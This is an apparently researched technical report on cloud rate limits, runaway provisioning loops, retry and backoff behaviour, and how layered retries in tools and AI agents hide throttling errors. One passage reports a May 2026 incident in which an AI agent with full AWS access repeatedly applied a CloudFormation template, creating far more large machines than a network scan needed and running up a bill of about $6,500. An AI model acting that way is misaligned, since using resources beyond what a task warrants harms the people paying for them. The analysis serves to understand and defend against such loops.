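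Groups and some kinds of fleet also keep acting on the target number of machines after the script has finished. If an EC2 fleet's target goes up, the fleet launches the additional machines itself. Azure's Compute Fleet can replace discounted Spot machines that Azure has taken back. Throttling or even stopping the script at that point doesn't change the target.

### Tokens and prices

None of the published limits depends on a machine's price. On EC2, launching a single machine uses one request token and one machine token, whether it is the smallest machine or a large GPU machine (one with the processors used for AI work). Azure and Google also count one request for a single machine of any size.

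Suppose one type of machine costs 1 cent per hour and another costs $10. A script that uses EC2's full bucket of 1,000 machine tokens would add $10 per hour to the bill with the first type and $10,000 per hour with the second. The request limits are the same for both types, although the account's quota may allow far fewer of the expensive machines.

Even EC2's limits on purchase requests don't depend on the size of the commitment. PurchaseReservedInstancesOffering buys a discount in return for a one- or three-year commitment. Its bucket holds 5 tokens and refills at 5 per second, so an account can send these requests two and a half times as fast as it can launch machines one by one. The bucket for PurchaseCapacityBlock, which reserves GPU machines for a fixed period, refills more slowly, at 0.15 tokens per second, or enough for 540 purchases per hour.

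Finding a host for an expensive machine probably takes the control plane about as much work as finding one for a cheap machine. Resource quotas track price somewhat better because they count CPUs. But unless the provider has a separate quota for GPUs, a 16-CPU machine with several GPUs counts the same toward a virtual CPU quota as one without any.

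## How fast a runaway loop can grow under these limits

The number of machines a provisioning loop can have running is at most the smallest of three numbers: how many launches the request limits have accepted so far, how many machines the resource quota allows, and how many the provider has hardware for. If the quota has room for M machines and the provider has hardware for H, the number of machines N after T seconds satisfies

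N ≤ min(B + rT, M, H)

Only B + rT grows with time. Once the loop has reached M or H, the request limits no longer affect its size.

The calculated totals come from the providers' published default limits, not from measurements. They assume that every bucket is full when the loop starts, that the loop uses each token as soon as it arrives, and that it never deletes anything, so most real loops would grow more slowly.

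### EC2 in one region

Leaving quotas and hardware aside for now, EC2's request limits allow 1,000 + 2T machines in the largest batches, or 5 + 2T with one machine per request. (Code from 2024 by the Go programming language project contains the same bucket sizes and refill rates, and gives AWS's page for the standard regions as their source.)

| Time since the loop started | Machines, largest batches | Machines, one per request |
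|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1 minute | 1,120 | 125 |
| 10 minutes | 2,200 | 1,205 |
| 1 hour | 8,200 | 7,205 |
| 8 hours | 58,600 | 57,605 |
| 24 hours | 173,800 | 172,805 |

After a minute, the batching loop has nine times as many machines as the other, but after an hour it has only 14% more.

The comment in AWS's sample launch script describes launching ten machines and then pausing for five seconds. That averages two machines per second, which matches the refill rate, so a faulty loop with the same pacing would add 7,200 machines per hour without ever receiving a throttling error.

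### Machine-hours and cost

The bill depends on how long the machines run as well as how many there are. The 1,000 machines from the initial burst run for the whole first hour, which makes 1,000 machine-hours. The loop adds another 7,200 machines at a steady rate during that hour. These run for half an hour on average and add 3,600 machine-hours, for a total of 4,600. A loop that launches one machine per request uses 3,605 machine-hours in the same period.

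Over h hours, the batching loop uses 1,000h + 3,600h² machine-hours, so the bill grows faster than the number of machines. From the first hour to the eighth, the number of machines rises about sevenfold, while the accumulated machine-hours rise 52-fold.

For the price of a cheap machine, InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) mentions a rented server at $5 per month, or about 0.7 cents per hour. It isn't an EC2 price, but it will do for a rough comparison. For an expensive one, Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, give $32.77 per hour for EC2's p4d.24xlarge, which has eight GPUs. If the provider charges for exactly the time each machine runs, the batching loop costs:

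| Running time | Machine-hours | At $5 per month each | At $32.77 per hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,600 | $32 | $151,000 |
| 8 hours | 238,400 | $1,600 | $7.8 million |
| 24 hours | 2,097,600 | $14,400 | $69 million |

The request limits keep the first hour's bill to about the price of a meal if the loop launches very cheap machines, but if it launches GPU machines, they allow a bill that could bankrupt a small company within a few hours. In practice, the quota or a hardware shortage would probably prevent anyone from getting 8,200 GPU machines in an hour, but the request limits would not.

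### Azure

Suppose a script on Azure creates each virtual machine with one request and its new network interface with another. Each machine then needs two writes in Resource Manager, one write in the network provider and one creation in the compute provider. The table shows how many machines the limit on each of these operations would allow on its own, for one principal working in one region.

| Service | Limit, per Microsoft and Microsoft | Machines after 1 minute | Machines after 1 hour |
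|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Manager | 200 writes, then 10 per second | 400 | 18,100 |
| Network provider | 1,000 writes per five minutes | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Compute provider | 1,500 creations, then 500 per minute | 2,000 | 31,500 |

The smallest number in each column is the effective limit. Resource Manager is the bottleneck at first, allowing 100 machines at once and then five per second. After three minutes the script reaches 1,000 machines, which uses up the network allowance, and it has to wait for the next five-minute period. From then on the network limit holds the average to 200 machines per minute, or 12,000 per hour. This is 1.7 times the rate EC2 allows for a loop that launches one machine per request.

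The script can use up each network allowance early in its five-minute period, so the machines appear in bursts. With ten principals, it could send all 2,000 writes for the first 1,000 machines at once.

If the script doesn't need new interfaces, the network limit no longer applies and each machine needs only one write in Resource Manager. Resource Manager is then the bottleneck for the first 13 minutes, and the compute provider is the bottleneck after that. The script could have 31,500 machines after an hour, nearly four times as many as a batching loop on EC2.

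### Google Cloud

A comparable growth curve can't be calculated for Google Cloud without a published default. Under a quota of Q requests per minute, a script that creates one machine per request could create about 60Q machines in an hour.

The missing figure hardly matters for a script that uses bulk calls, because two calls are enough to reach Google Cloud's limit of 8,000 machines being created at once. Under EC2's request limits, launching that many would take 58 minutes. If Google has the hardware and quickly builds 5,000 machines from a single call, those machines use nearly 5,000 machine-hours in the first hour. That is more than a loop could use on EC2 by launching machines for the entire hour at the fastest rate the limits allow.

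### How long throttling delays the quota

Ordinary accounts don't have room for 8,200 machines, so the more practical question is how long throttling keeps a loop from filling its quota. Without request limits, the loop could order all M machines at once. With them, it places the last order when B + rT = M. The delay D is therefore

D = (M − B)/r if M is greater than B, and zero otherwise.

The next table applies this to EC2 and gives the equivalent for Azure and Google Cloud. The Azure column assumes one principal, a new network interface for each machine, and a network allowance that starts when the loop starts.

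| Room in the quota | EC2, largest batches | EC2, one per request | Azure | Google Cloud, bulk calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 machines | None | 1.5 seconds | None | None |
| 500 machines | None | 4 minutes 8 seconds | 80 seconds | None |
| 5,000 machines | 33 minutes 20 seconds | 41 minutes 38 seconds | About 23 minutes | None |

Many quotas count virtual CPUs, so M depends on the type of machine. A quota of 768 virtual CPUs allows eight machines with 96 each, such as the p4d.24xlarge, or 384 machines with two each. A loop that launches one machine per request on EC2 fills this quota in 1.5 seconds with the large machines and in a little over three minutes with the small ones. Throttling therefore gives the owner the least time when the machines are large and each one costs the most.

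The delay also shows how much money throttling saves. Of the M machines, M − B start later than they otherwise would, by D/2 seconds on average, so the saving is

(M − B) × D/2 = (M − B)²/(2r) machine-seconds.

If the loop launches machines in batches and the account has room for 5,000, throttling delays 4,000 of them by an average of 1,000 seconds, which avoids 1,111 machine-hours. At $32.77 per machine-hour, that saves about $36,000. But if nobody notices the loop for 24 hours, the 5,000 machines would run for 120,000 machine-hours without throttling and cost $3.9 million, so throttling reduces the bill by 0.9%.

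With room for 500 machines and one machine per request, throttling saves 17 machine-hours out of 12,000 over the day, or 0.14%. With room for eight, it saves a few machine-seconds, worth only a few cents even at the GPU price, and the eight machines would still cost $6,300 over the day.

### How long people take to react

These delays help if someone can stop the loop before the delays end. CloudTrail, AWS's log of the requests in an account, records a launch within minutes, according to InfoQ. The cost of the launch takes up to 24 hours to appear in AWS's billing data, which AWS Budgets relies on to send spending alerts.

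Suppose an alert on launches goes off after five minutes, and someone needs ten more to find the script and revoke its access. In those 15 minutes, EC2's request limits allow the script to launch 1,805 machines one at a time, or 2,800 in batches. If the account had room for 5,000 machines, throttling prevents between 2,200 and 3,195 launches. If it had room for only 500, the script fills the quota within about four minutes, so throttling doesn't reduce the number of machines launched by the time its access is revoked.

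If it takes R seconds to stop the loop, throttling reduces the number of machines running by then only if the quota, M, is greater than B + rR. For an owner who relies on billing data and reacts after 24 hours, the quota would have to exceed 172,805 machines in one region, so throttling provides essentially no protection.

AWS also lets customers set an alarm that goes off when they approach the request limits. This could be quicker than waiting for somebody to read the log, but it only works for fast loops. A script that launches one machine every ten seconds uses a twentieth of the sustained rate and would not trigger the alarm.

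A script that launches one machine every ten seconds gives its owner more time to stop it than throttling alone would. It takes 83 minutes to launch 500 machines, compared with about four minutes for a script that runs as fast as EC2 allows. An AI agent that takes ten seconds to write and run each launch command is just as slow, unless it writes a script to do the launching or requests many machines at once.

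### Actions with smaller buckets

For a few other actions, EC2's limits are low enough to slow a loop noticeably. One is creating a VPC endpoint, a private connection between a customer's cloud network and another service. The bucket for this action holds 4 tokens and refills at 0.3 per second, so a loop can create 22 endpoints in the first minute and 1,084 in the first hour. Reaching 50 endpoints takes two and a half minutes, compared with 22.5 seconds for 50 machines launched one at a time.

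A low limit on one action can also slow the rest of a loop. If a script creates an endpoint for every machine and waits for it before continuing, it can launch at most 1,084 machines in an hour instead of 7,205. But if it launches the machine first and ignores errors from the endpoint request, it still launches machines at the usual rate.

Requests for NAT gateways, which connect private machines to the internet, draw on a bucket of 10 tokens that refills at 1 per second. That allows 3,610 requests in the first hour, about half the number allowed for single-machine launches. A script that builds a complete network around every machine would probably hit several of these limits before the launch limit.

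The bucket for buying GPU capacity blocks holds 10 tokens and refills at 0.15 per second, so a loop could make 19 purchases in the first minute and 550 in the first hour. Searching for available blocks has its own bucket with the same values, so running a new search before every purchase doesn't slow the loop.

The low refill rate protects the customer less here than it does for endpoints, because ten purchases go through without delay and each commits the customer to paying for GPU machines. A loop that makes ten wrong purchases has already done most of the damage an owner would care about.

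The lowest refill rate in AWS's table is 0.1 per second, which applies to a few rare actions such as copying a machine image to or from storage. Even that rate allows 8,640 requests per day on top of the initial burst.

### Several regions and accounts

EC2's limits apply per account and region, so a loop that works in several of them multiplies its total. With A accounts and R regions, the request limits allow

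A × R × (B + rT)

launches. A batching loop in one account and ten regions could launch 10,000 machines at once and have 82,000 after an hour. With five such accounts it could have 410,000.

If the resource quotas also apply per region, the delay D stays the same, because the loop fills all ten quotas in parallel. If each region has room for 500 machines and each request creates one, the loop has 5,000 machines after just over four minutes. In a single region with room for 5,000, it would take almost 42 minutes. The owner therefore has much less time when a quota is spread over many regions than when the same quota applies in one.

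On Azure, the rate at which a script can create machines doesn't grow in proportion to the number of regions it uses. A script that runs in one place under one identity has a single Resource Manager allowance of 600 writes per minute, however many regions it creates machines in. At two writes per machine, that allows 300 machines per minute. Going from one region to ten would speed up the script by only half, from 200 machines per minute to 300.

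Such a script could create machines faster by using more identities. At two writes per machine, Resource Manager's cap for all principals combined would allow 4,500 machines per minute, but the network limits would hold a script creating machines in ten regions to 2,000 per minute. On EC2, extra identities in the same account make no difference.

### Launch speeds in real incidents

Reports of stolen credentials give some idea of how these limits work in practice. Attackers who mine cryptocurrency use scripts to start as many machines as they can, so if request limits were a serious obstacle, it should show up in these reports.

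AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes attacks that began on 2 November 2025. Mining programs were running within ten minutes of the attacker's first access to an account. The attacker created 14 Auto Scaling groups, each with a desired size of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. Together, the groups would start with 280 machines and could grow to 13,986.

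Under its ordinary request limits, EC2 would have accepted 280 launches at once if they were requested in batches, or within 2 minutes 18 seconds if they were requested one at a time. Over ten minutes, it would have accepted between 1,205 and 2,200. The attacker's initial order was therefore well within the limits, even if launches by Auto Scaling count against them, which they probably don't. AWS doesn't say how many machines were running at any given time, so a closer comparison isn't possible.

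Resource quotas seem to have mattered a lot more than request throttling. The attacker looked up the account's EC2 quotas before launching anything, and used both spot and ordinary machines because each kind has its own quota. After exhausting the quotas for Auto Scaling, the attacker launched more machines directly to use up the rest of the EC2 quota. AWS mentions no throttling errors.

In the intrusion that Brucato and Clark investigated for the security company Sysdig, a shortage of available hardware limited the attacker. On 28 November 2025 the attacker, who had probably used a language model to write code and choose targets, tried five times to launch a p5.48xlarge, a large GPU machine, and got an "Insufficient capacity" error each time. The attacker then launched one p4d.24xlarge and terminated it after five minutes, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

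A full RunInstances bucket would have accepted all five failed requests in one second and the sixth within the next. The attacker also controlled 19 identities, but these would not have sped up EC2 launches because they shared an account. The GPU machine cost about $2.73 for five minutes and would have cost roughly $23,600 for a month. Request limits would not have reduced that cost, because it came from a single machine.

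An older case shows how quickly a script can spread across regions. In December 2023 or January 2024, an attacker set up groups of containers (packaged programs) in at least 17 regions in under two minutes, according to Datadog Security Labs, which estimates that thousands of containers ran. The attacker used Fargate, an AWS service that runs containers without the customer launching any machines, so EC2's launch limits would not have applied. Those limits would have allowed 4,165 machines launched one at a time across 17 regions in two minutes, or 21,080 launched in batches.

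A different attacker in the same report requested only two large machines, in a region the account had never used. AWS refused the request until it had validated the account's access to that region, which could take up to four hours according to the error message. Datadog Security Labs thinks AWS had probably flagged the activity as suspicious. A check like this could delay an attacker or faulty script that moves into new regions for far longer than throttling would, but it isn't guaranteed to trigger.

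The closest case to a runaway agent happened in May 2026. According to InfoQ, an operator gave an AI agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network, by a deadline. The agent wrote a template for CloudFormation, AWS's service for creating resources from a file, that specified five machines with 48 virtual CPUs each, plus load balancers and other resources. It then applied the template repeatedly, creating another copy of the resources each time. People in the DN42 community thought a $5-per-month server would have been enough.

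The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30, which it later reduced to $1,894. The original charge averages $272 per hour over 24 hours. A machine with 48 virtual CPUs almost certainly costs more than $1 per hour, so the agent can't have had more than about 272 of them running on average. EC2 accepts 272 launches of one machine each in two and a quarter minutes, far less than the day the agent had.

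## What client libraries do when a request is throttled

A provisioning loop can continue after a throttled request without special code. Most scripts send requests through a client library, ready-made code that turns a line such as "launch one machine" into a signed request. If the provider throttles the request, the library usually waits a moment and sends it again. The script gets an error only if the library gives up. AWS calls its client libraries SDKs (software development kits) and publishes them for Python, Java and several other languages. Its command line tool retries in much the same way.

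### One refused launch

Suppose a Python script asks EC2 for one machine when the RunInstances bucket is empty, and EC2 replies with RequestLimitExceeded. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the library then does the following:

1. It classifies the error as throttling, as transient (a brief fault such as a dropped connection) or as not worth retrying. A missing permission is not worth retrying, so that error goes straight back to the script.
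2. It counts the attempts so far. The default maximum is three, including the first. After the third, the script gets the error.
3. It checks its retry budget, an allowance that runs down when too many retries fail. If the budget is empty, the script gets the error.
4. It calculates a waiting time, waits, and sends the request again.

If the second or third attempt succeeds, the script receives an ordinary success reply and moves on to its next launch. In the Python library, every reply includes the number of retries in its RetryAttempts field, but according to AWS's *Retries*, the log mentions retries only at its most detailed level, which is meant for debugging. The command line tool reports them only when run with the --debug option.

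The library checks the error code first and uses the HTTP status only if it doesn't recognize the code. EC2 returns RequestLimitExceeded with status 503. If the library didn't recognize that code, it would treat the 503 as a transient error and retry after 25 milliseconds on average instead of half a second.

### Throttling errors and full quotas

AWS lists 14 error codes that its libraries treat as throttling. The list includes RequestLimitExceeded but not EC2's two quota errors, InstanceLimitExceeded and VcpuLimitExceeded. The libraries should therefore return a quota error to the script at once, unless it comes with a status such as 500 or 503, which they would treat as a transient fault.

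The list also contains LimitExceededException, a name that could also describe a full quota. If an AWS service uses the name that way, the library makes two pointless retries before it stops.

On Google Cloud, exceeding the request rate limit and exceeding the machine quota can both return status 403. A client that doesn't retry any 403 therefore drops launches that would have succeeded a minute later, while one that retries them all keeps requesting machines the quota doesn't allow.

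Azure's throttling status, 429, is less of a problem. Microsoft says some resource providers also return it for an overload that the customer's request didn't cause, but waiting is a sensible response to that too.

### Backoff and jitter

Waiting longer after each failed attempt is called backoff. AWS's libraries calculate each wait as

delay = u × min(20 seconds, b × 2ⁿ)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, b is the base delay, and n is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base delay is 1,000 milliseconds for throttling errors and 50 milliseconds for transient ones.

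After the first throttling error, the client waits between 0 and 1 second, or half a second on average. After the second, it waits between 0 and 2 seconds, or one second on average. The waits in a launch that uses all three attempts total 1.5 seconds on average and 3 seconds at most.

The random factor is called jitter. Without it, a hundred programs whose requests EC2 refused at the same moment would all retry exactly one second later, and EC2 would refuse nearly all of those requests again.

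The number of attempts makes a large difference to the total wait, as the same formula shows for higher maximums:

| Maximum attempts | Average total wait | Longest total wait | Budget used if all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (default) | 1.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 10 tokens |
| 5 | 7.5 seconds | 15 seconds | 20 tokens |
| 10 | 55.5 seconds | 111 seconds | 45 tokens |

In Python, it is easy to allow one more attempt than intended. Setting max_attempts to 3 in AWS's configuration file allows three attempts in total, but setting it to 3 in a program's code allows three retries after the first attempt.

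Some AWS services send their own waiting time in a header with the error. The library waits at least as long as its own formula gives, and at most five seconds longer, whatever the header says. With three attempts, the total wait can't exceed 13 seconds, so a service couldn't use this header to delay a suspicious script for an hour.

These waits suit single-machine launches on EC2 fairly well. The request bucket gains two tokens per second, so the next token arrives soon. Most tokens that arrive while the library waits are kept, because the bucket holds five, or two and a half seconds' worth.

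Retries can succeed for a large batch only if EC2's machine bucket is short by about six machines or fewer, because the bucket gains six tokens in the library's longest wait of three seconds. If the shortfall is larger, the script gets an error within seconds and has to do the waiting itself. For example, if a script asks for 1,000 machines when the bucket is empty, the bucket needs 500 seconds to refill.

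### The retry budget

The retry budget (AWS's term is retry quota) is also a token bucket, but it is part of the client library and is separate from the buckets EC2 uses to count requests. It starts with 500 tokens, and each retry after a throttling error uses 5, so the library can make 100 such retries without a success. At two retries per launch, that is enough for 50 failed launches in a row. A script that sends these launches one after another would take about 75 seconds, plus the time for the requests themselves.

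Successes put tokens back. A launch that succeeds at once adds one token, and a successful retry returns the five tokens it cost. AWS says that throttling begins to drain the budget when it affects more than about 32% of requests. That figure follows if EC2 refuses each attempt with the same probability f. A launch that succeeds on its second attempt breaks even, one that succeeds on its third loses five tokens, and one that fails three times loses ten. The gains and losses balance when

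1 − f = 5f²(1 − f) + 10f³

and the solution is f ≈ 0.32.

A loop on EC2 can pass that point by being only slightly too fast. On the same assumption, a loop that starts 2.07 launches per second through one client makes about 2.9 attempts per second, including retries. EC2 accepts two of them and refuses the rest, about 32%. A loop that tries to start launches more than about 4% faster than the refill rate will therefore eventually empty its budget.

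The loop continues even when the budget is empty. AWS states that the budget "never delays or blocks the initial request", so the library still sends each new launch request once. If EC2 refuses it, the library returns the error immediately. A script that ignores errors then moves on to the next launch without the 1.5 seconds of waiting, so it sends requests faster than it did before the budget ran out.

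AWS has dealt with this problem for four operations that wait for messages or tasks to arrive, but not for RunInstances. Programs typically call those four in a tight loop, so the library adds a delay even when the budget is empty.

The budget is also easy to reset, usually by accident. Each client, the object a program creates to communicate with one service, typically has its own budget, although AWS says the exact scope varies by library. Separate processes and computers never share a budget. A script that crashes and restarts therefore gets another 500 tokens, and a program that creates a new client for every launch has a full budget each time.

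The retry budget hardly limits a script or AI agent that runs its launch commands through the AWS command line tool. Each command starts a new process with its own 500 tokens, and at the default of three attempts, a launch command can use at most ten of them before it ends.

### Adaptive mode

In AWS's standard mode, which AWS recommends for most programs, the client waits only between attempts. Adaptive mode can also delay first attempts. It adds a rate limiter to the client that tracks throttling errors and lowers the rate of all requests, including new launches.

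Of the features in AWS's libraries, adaptive mode comes closest to slowing the loop itself, but only to about the rate the provider accepts. AWS's *Configure retry behavior in the Amazon SDK for Java 2.x* describes the aim as "ideally causing zero throttling errors". A fast loop in adaptive mode would still launch close to two machines per second on EC2, with fewer errors to alert anybody. Restarting the script presumably resets the limiter, since it belongs to a single client.

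AWS advises against adaptive mode as a general default. All requests from a client share adaptive mode's limiter, so refused launches also slow status checks sent through the same client. In versions of the AWS SDK for Java before 2.26.0, a fault kept adaptive mode from delaying first attempts. A program can still select that behavior in its code.

### The change of defaults in 2026

Until recently, the AWS libraries for Java, Python, Ruby, PHP and C++ and the AWS command line tool used an older setting, legacy mode, by default, according to AWS's May 2026 announcement. The tool's documentation, however, lists legacy mode as the default only for version 1, and standard mode for version 2. Legacy mode had no standardized retry budget, and some libraries in that mode kept retrying up to the maximum number of attempts no matter how many requests were failing.

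In legacy mode, the Java library had a budget of 500 tokens, but retries after throttling errors used none of them. The budget would therefore not stop a loop from retrying throttled launches indefinitely. AWS concedes that this mode "fails to protect downstream services from retry storms".

AWS had planned to make standard mode the default on 31 July 2025, but the libraries were still using legacy mode in May 2026. That month, AWS announced a new date of November 2026 and let customers try the new behavior early. According to AWS's developer blog, the updated behavior has been the default since 10 November 2026, though availability varies by library. A script that runs on an older version of a library presumably keeps the old defaults until someone updates the library.

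The main effect on a runaway loop is that errors reach the script sooner. The default number of attempts falls from five to three in Python and from four to three in Java. Waiting time in Java hardly changes, because legacy mode had a base delay of half a second and waited at most 3.5 seconds over its three retries. AWS warns customers that they may see more errors if their programs relied on many attempts.

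Customers can undo most of this change. Any maximum they had already set still applies, and setting AWS_RETRY_MODE=legacy restores the old mode in the libraries that had it. AWS made the change to shorten outages and reduce delays for customers, so it had no particular reason to stop them from undoing it.

### Waiting on Azure and Google Cloud

Azure returns the wait time in a Retry-After value. If that value is 40 seconds, a client using AWS's default formula would make all three attempts within about three seconds, and Azure would reject all three. A client that reads the value sends one request after 40 seconds, which should succeed unless other programs have already used the new tokens.

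Retry-After therefore helps a runaway loop, because a loop that waits the specified time wastes no requests and resumes creating machines as soon as Azure allows it.

Compute Engine restores a project's allowance at the start of the next minute, so the client can work out from the clock how long to wait. Google Cloud advises customers to wait a minute and try again. If a project runs out at 10:00:15, three attempts on AWS's retry schedule would all fail by 10:00:18, and five would all fail by 10:00:30. Ten attempts take 55.5 seconds on average, so they would probably last until the allowance returns at 10:01:00.

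Whether a throttling error reaches a script on Azure or Google Cloud depends on the script's client library. Microsoft says only that an Azure library "might have an auto retry configuration", and Google doesn't specify in its advice whether the library or the customer's own code should wait. Neither company gives a default number of attempts in its description of throttling, so the script's owner has to check the library for it.

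### Whether retries turn a refusal into a delay

Backoff can't get a loop more than B + rT launches, because that limit on accepted requests holds however the client spaces them. But backoff can help the loop get nearly that many, and it hides throttling errors from the script. Without automatic retries, the first such error might have ended the loop.

Suppose a script sends four single-machine launches per second to EC2 and stops at the first error it receives. If the client library doesn't retry, the script empties the bucket after 2.5 seconds (5 ÷ (4 − 2)) and stops with about ten machines.

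With the default of three attempts, the script stops only if all three fail. Suppose nobody else is using the bucket, and EC2 adds two tokens once per second. The next refill is then x seconds away, where x is at most 1, and both retries have to come before it. The first wait is anywhere from 0 to 1 second and the second anywhere from 0 to 2, so the possible pairs of waits fill a rectangle with an area of 2. The pairs that add up to less than x fill a triangle with an area of x²/2. The probability of a final error is therefore

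(x²/2) ÷ 2 = x²/4

The chance that a refusal stops the script is at most one in four, and one in twelve on average if refusals come at random moments within the second. The time the requests take to travel lowers it slightly. The script would probably stop within a minute or two, by which time it might have a hundred machines instead of ten.

With five attempts, the same reasoning gives x⁴/1,536, or one in 7,680 on average. Even if EC2 refused the first attempt at all 500 launches, the probability that any of them ended in an error would be about 6%, so the script would very likely fill a quota of 500 machines without receiving a throttling error.

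Limiting the number of attempts does let the throttling error reach the script, and AWS's new default does this far better than a limit of five attempts would. But an operator who keeps seeing throttling errors is likely to raise the limit, which removes the protection. The protection also fails if the script catches the error and continues, or if another tool or an AI agent starts the launch again.

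Backoff also protects the provider. A script that sends 50 launches per second without waiting has two accepted and 48 refused every second. A script that sends one request at a time and backs off might have one or two refused per second, and it still gets about two machines a second. EC2 does far less useless work, but the customer's bill is the same.

Most customers who hit a request limit want the machines they asked for. For a build system that needs 50 machines, waiting is better than failing after the first five. The library retries the build system's throttled requests just as it retries those from a runaway loop.

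## Provisioning tools and AI agents that retry on top of the library

Many people create cloud machines through a provisioning tool, a controller or an AI agent, and these often retry failed requests themselves. When a client library stops after three failed attempts, the tool that called it may treat all three as one failure and call the library again.

### How retries multiply

Suppose an AI agent runs a provisioning tool that calls a client library, and each makes up to three attempts. The library sends three requests and returns an error to the tool. The tool tries twice more, and each time the library treats the call as a new request and restarts its count. The library has then sent nine requests, and the tool reports an error to the agent. If the agent runs the tool twice more, the total reaches 27.

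If each of *n* layers makes *a* attempts, one intended action can produce *aⁿ* requests. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the example of five layers of services above a failing database, where three tries per layer raise the database's load 243-fold (3⁵). The article calls these "three retries at each layer", but three retries after a first attempt would make four attempts per layer and 1,024 requests (4⁵).

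These totals are worst cases, because the layers stop retrying as soon as one request succeeds. The totals also count requests rather than machines. More importantly for a runaway loop, throttling errors almost never reach whatever might have stopped it.

With the library's three attempts alone, about one refused single-machine launch in twelve ends in an error, if nobody else is using EC2's request bucket. Now add a tool that calls the library up to three times without pausing between calls. An error gets through only if all six of the library's waits fit into the x seconds before EC2's next refill. Three of the waits last up to one second and three up to two seconds, so the probability is

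(x⁶/720) ÷ (1³ × 2³) = x⁶/5,760

or one in 40,320 on average. With the second layer, a script that stops at its first error would almost certainly fill its quota before receiving one.

The Amazon Builders' Library recommends retrying at a single point in the stack for operations that use few resources, and AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* also tells customers to work out which layer should retry. This is hard to follow because different companies usually write the library, the tool and the agent, and each has its own retry defaults.

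### Terraform

HashiCorp's Terraform creates the resources a customer lists in a file, using a separate plug-in for each cloud. According to HashiCorp's *Retries and Waiters*, the AWS plug-in raises the library's maximum to 25 retries by default, which takes roughly an hour. HashiCorp calls this default very high and says it dates from before the plug-in had its own codebase.

AWS's current formula caps each wait at 20 seconds, so 25 retries would take only about three and a half minutes on average. Either Terraform allows much longer waits than the library's default, or HashiCorp's figure comes from an older library.

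Retrying for an hour can get requests through that would fail with the library's retries alone. A request for 1,000 machines that finds EC2's machine bucket empty would probably succeed, since the bucket refills in 500 seconds. The person running Terraform would probably notice only that creating the machines took a long time.

HashiCorp lowered the retry limit for certain network errors that retrying typically can't fix. In those cases, the plug-in stops after ten retries, or about 30 seconds.

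The plug-in also adds a second layer of retries around some operations. AWS may reject a request that depends on a permission created seconds earlier, because the change hasn't yet reached every AWS service. The plug-in repeats such operations, typically for up to two minutes. If the library is still retrying a throttled request at that point, HashiCorp's recommended code calls the operation once more, outside the time limit. The library then starts a new count of 25, so an operation with a two-minute limit can take an hour.

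On Google Cloud, throttling errors do sometimes reach the person running the tool. A HashiCorp support article describes customers whose Terraform runs exceeded a limit of 1,200 DNS requests per minute per user. Terraform was making read requests to work out what to change, and the 429 error appeared in its output. The message began with "Quota exceeded", although the limit was on the rate of requests.

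HashiCorp suggests splitting the configuration, waiting longer between runs, or using several Google accounts, each with its own credentials. Google applies this limit per user, so adding accounts raises the combined limit.

### Controllers and homemade loops

A reconciling controller such as Azure Service Operator has no retry limit, because it compares the resources with their specification again at every check. A Kubernetes node autoscaler keeps trying to add machines as long as programs are waiting for room to run.

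Azure Service Operator checks each resource every 60 minutes by default, and some customers have lengthened the interval to 24 hours. If Azure throttles a write, the operator's controller can send it again at a later check. The error appears only in the resource's status and the controller's logs, so a person has to look for it.

RunsOn tries to avoid throttling by passing launches through its own token bucket at about two per second. The AWS library retries any launches that EC2 still refuses. RunsOn also waits when the virtual CPU quota is full. It raises an alert at most once an hour, tries again after a minute, and doesn't count the failure toward the job's maximum number of launch attempts. The job fails only if the quota is too small for even the smallest machine it can use.

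This is sensible for a build system, because builds normally free up quota as they finish. But it also turns a quota error into a delay. If a faulty workflow kept adding jobs, RunsOn would presumably keep the account at its quota until somebody cancelled the jobs.

A workflow engine, which runs a series of jobs and can rerun those that fail, adds another layer of retries. If it runs a failing Terraform job three times, an hour of retries becomes three hours.

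Many retry loops are a few lines in somebody's script, and mistakes are easy to make. AWS publishes a sample script that requests 50 machines at once and waits 25 seconds after an error, long enough for EC2 to add 50 tokens to the machine bucket. When the script gives up, its final message reports three retries, but the code makes four, for a total of five attempts. If the library also makes three attempts each time, EC2 receives up to 15 requests. The loop treats all errors alike, so it would also make five attempts when the caller lacks permission to launch machines.

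| Layer | After a throttling error | How long it continues | Where the error appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS command line tool, version 2 | Two retries | Up to 3 seconds of waiting on EC2 | Debug output, then an error message |
| HashiCorp's AWS plug-in for Terraform | 25 retries | Roughly an hour | Debug log, then an error message |
| AWS's sample script | Four retries, 25 seconds apart | 100 seconds of waiting, plus the library's | A message after each failure |
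| RunsOn | Library retries, with launches already spaced out | Depends on the library and the job | Logs |
| Azure Service Operator | Another write at a later check | No fixed end | Resource status and logs |

### Launches whose reply is lost

Retrying after a throttling error doesn't duplicate machines, because EC2 rejected the original request. But after a timeout, EC2 may already have launched the machines, so a retry can launch a second set.

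Throttling can also cause timeouts in the outer layers. Suppose an agent's software waits 30 seconds for each command. The agent starts a launch script, EC2 throttles it, and the script waits for tokens. After 30 seconds the agent's software reports a timeout but leaves the script running. If the agent then starts the script again, both copies may launch machines.

Client tokens prevent some of these duplicates because EC2 ignores a repeated launch request that carries the same token. If the client reuses a token but changes the settings, AWS normally returns an IdempotentParameterMismatch error.

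If the caller doesn't provide a token, AWS uses a randomly generated one. This should cover the library's own retries, which repeat the same request. But a new call from a tool or agent gets a new random token, so EC2 treats it as a separate launch.

In the example with three layers, the 27 requests would carry nine different tokens. If every launch succeeded and every reply got lost, which is very unlikely, EC2 would create nine sets of machines. AWS's sample script doesn't set a token either, so its five attempts could create 250 machines instead of 50. To prevent this, the outermost layer has to choose the token and pass it down.

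Retrying with the same token can still create duplicates. If a launch request names an availability zone (one of several separate locations within a region) or a subnet, which belongs to one zone, the token applies only in that zone. Otherwise, it applies across the whole region. An agent that tries another zone after a timeout can therefore launch a second set of machines with the same token. AWS still recommends naming a zone, because requests that don't name one can fail when any zone in the region is down.

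Client tokens do not stop an ordinary runaway loop, because each launch is a new request and correctly carries a new token.

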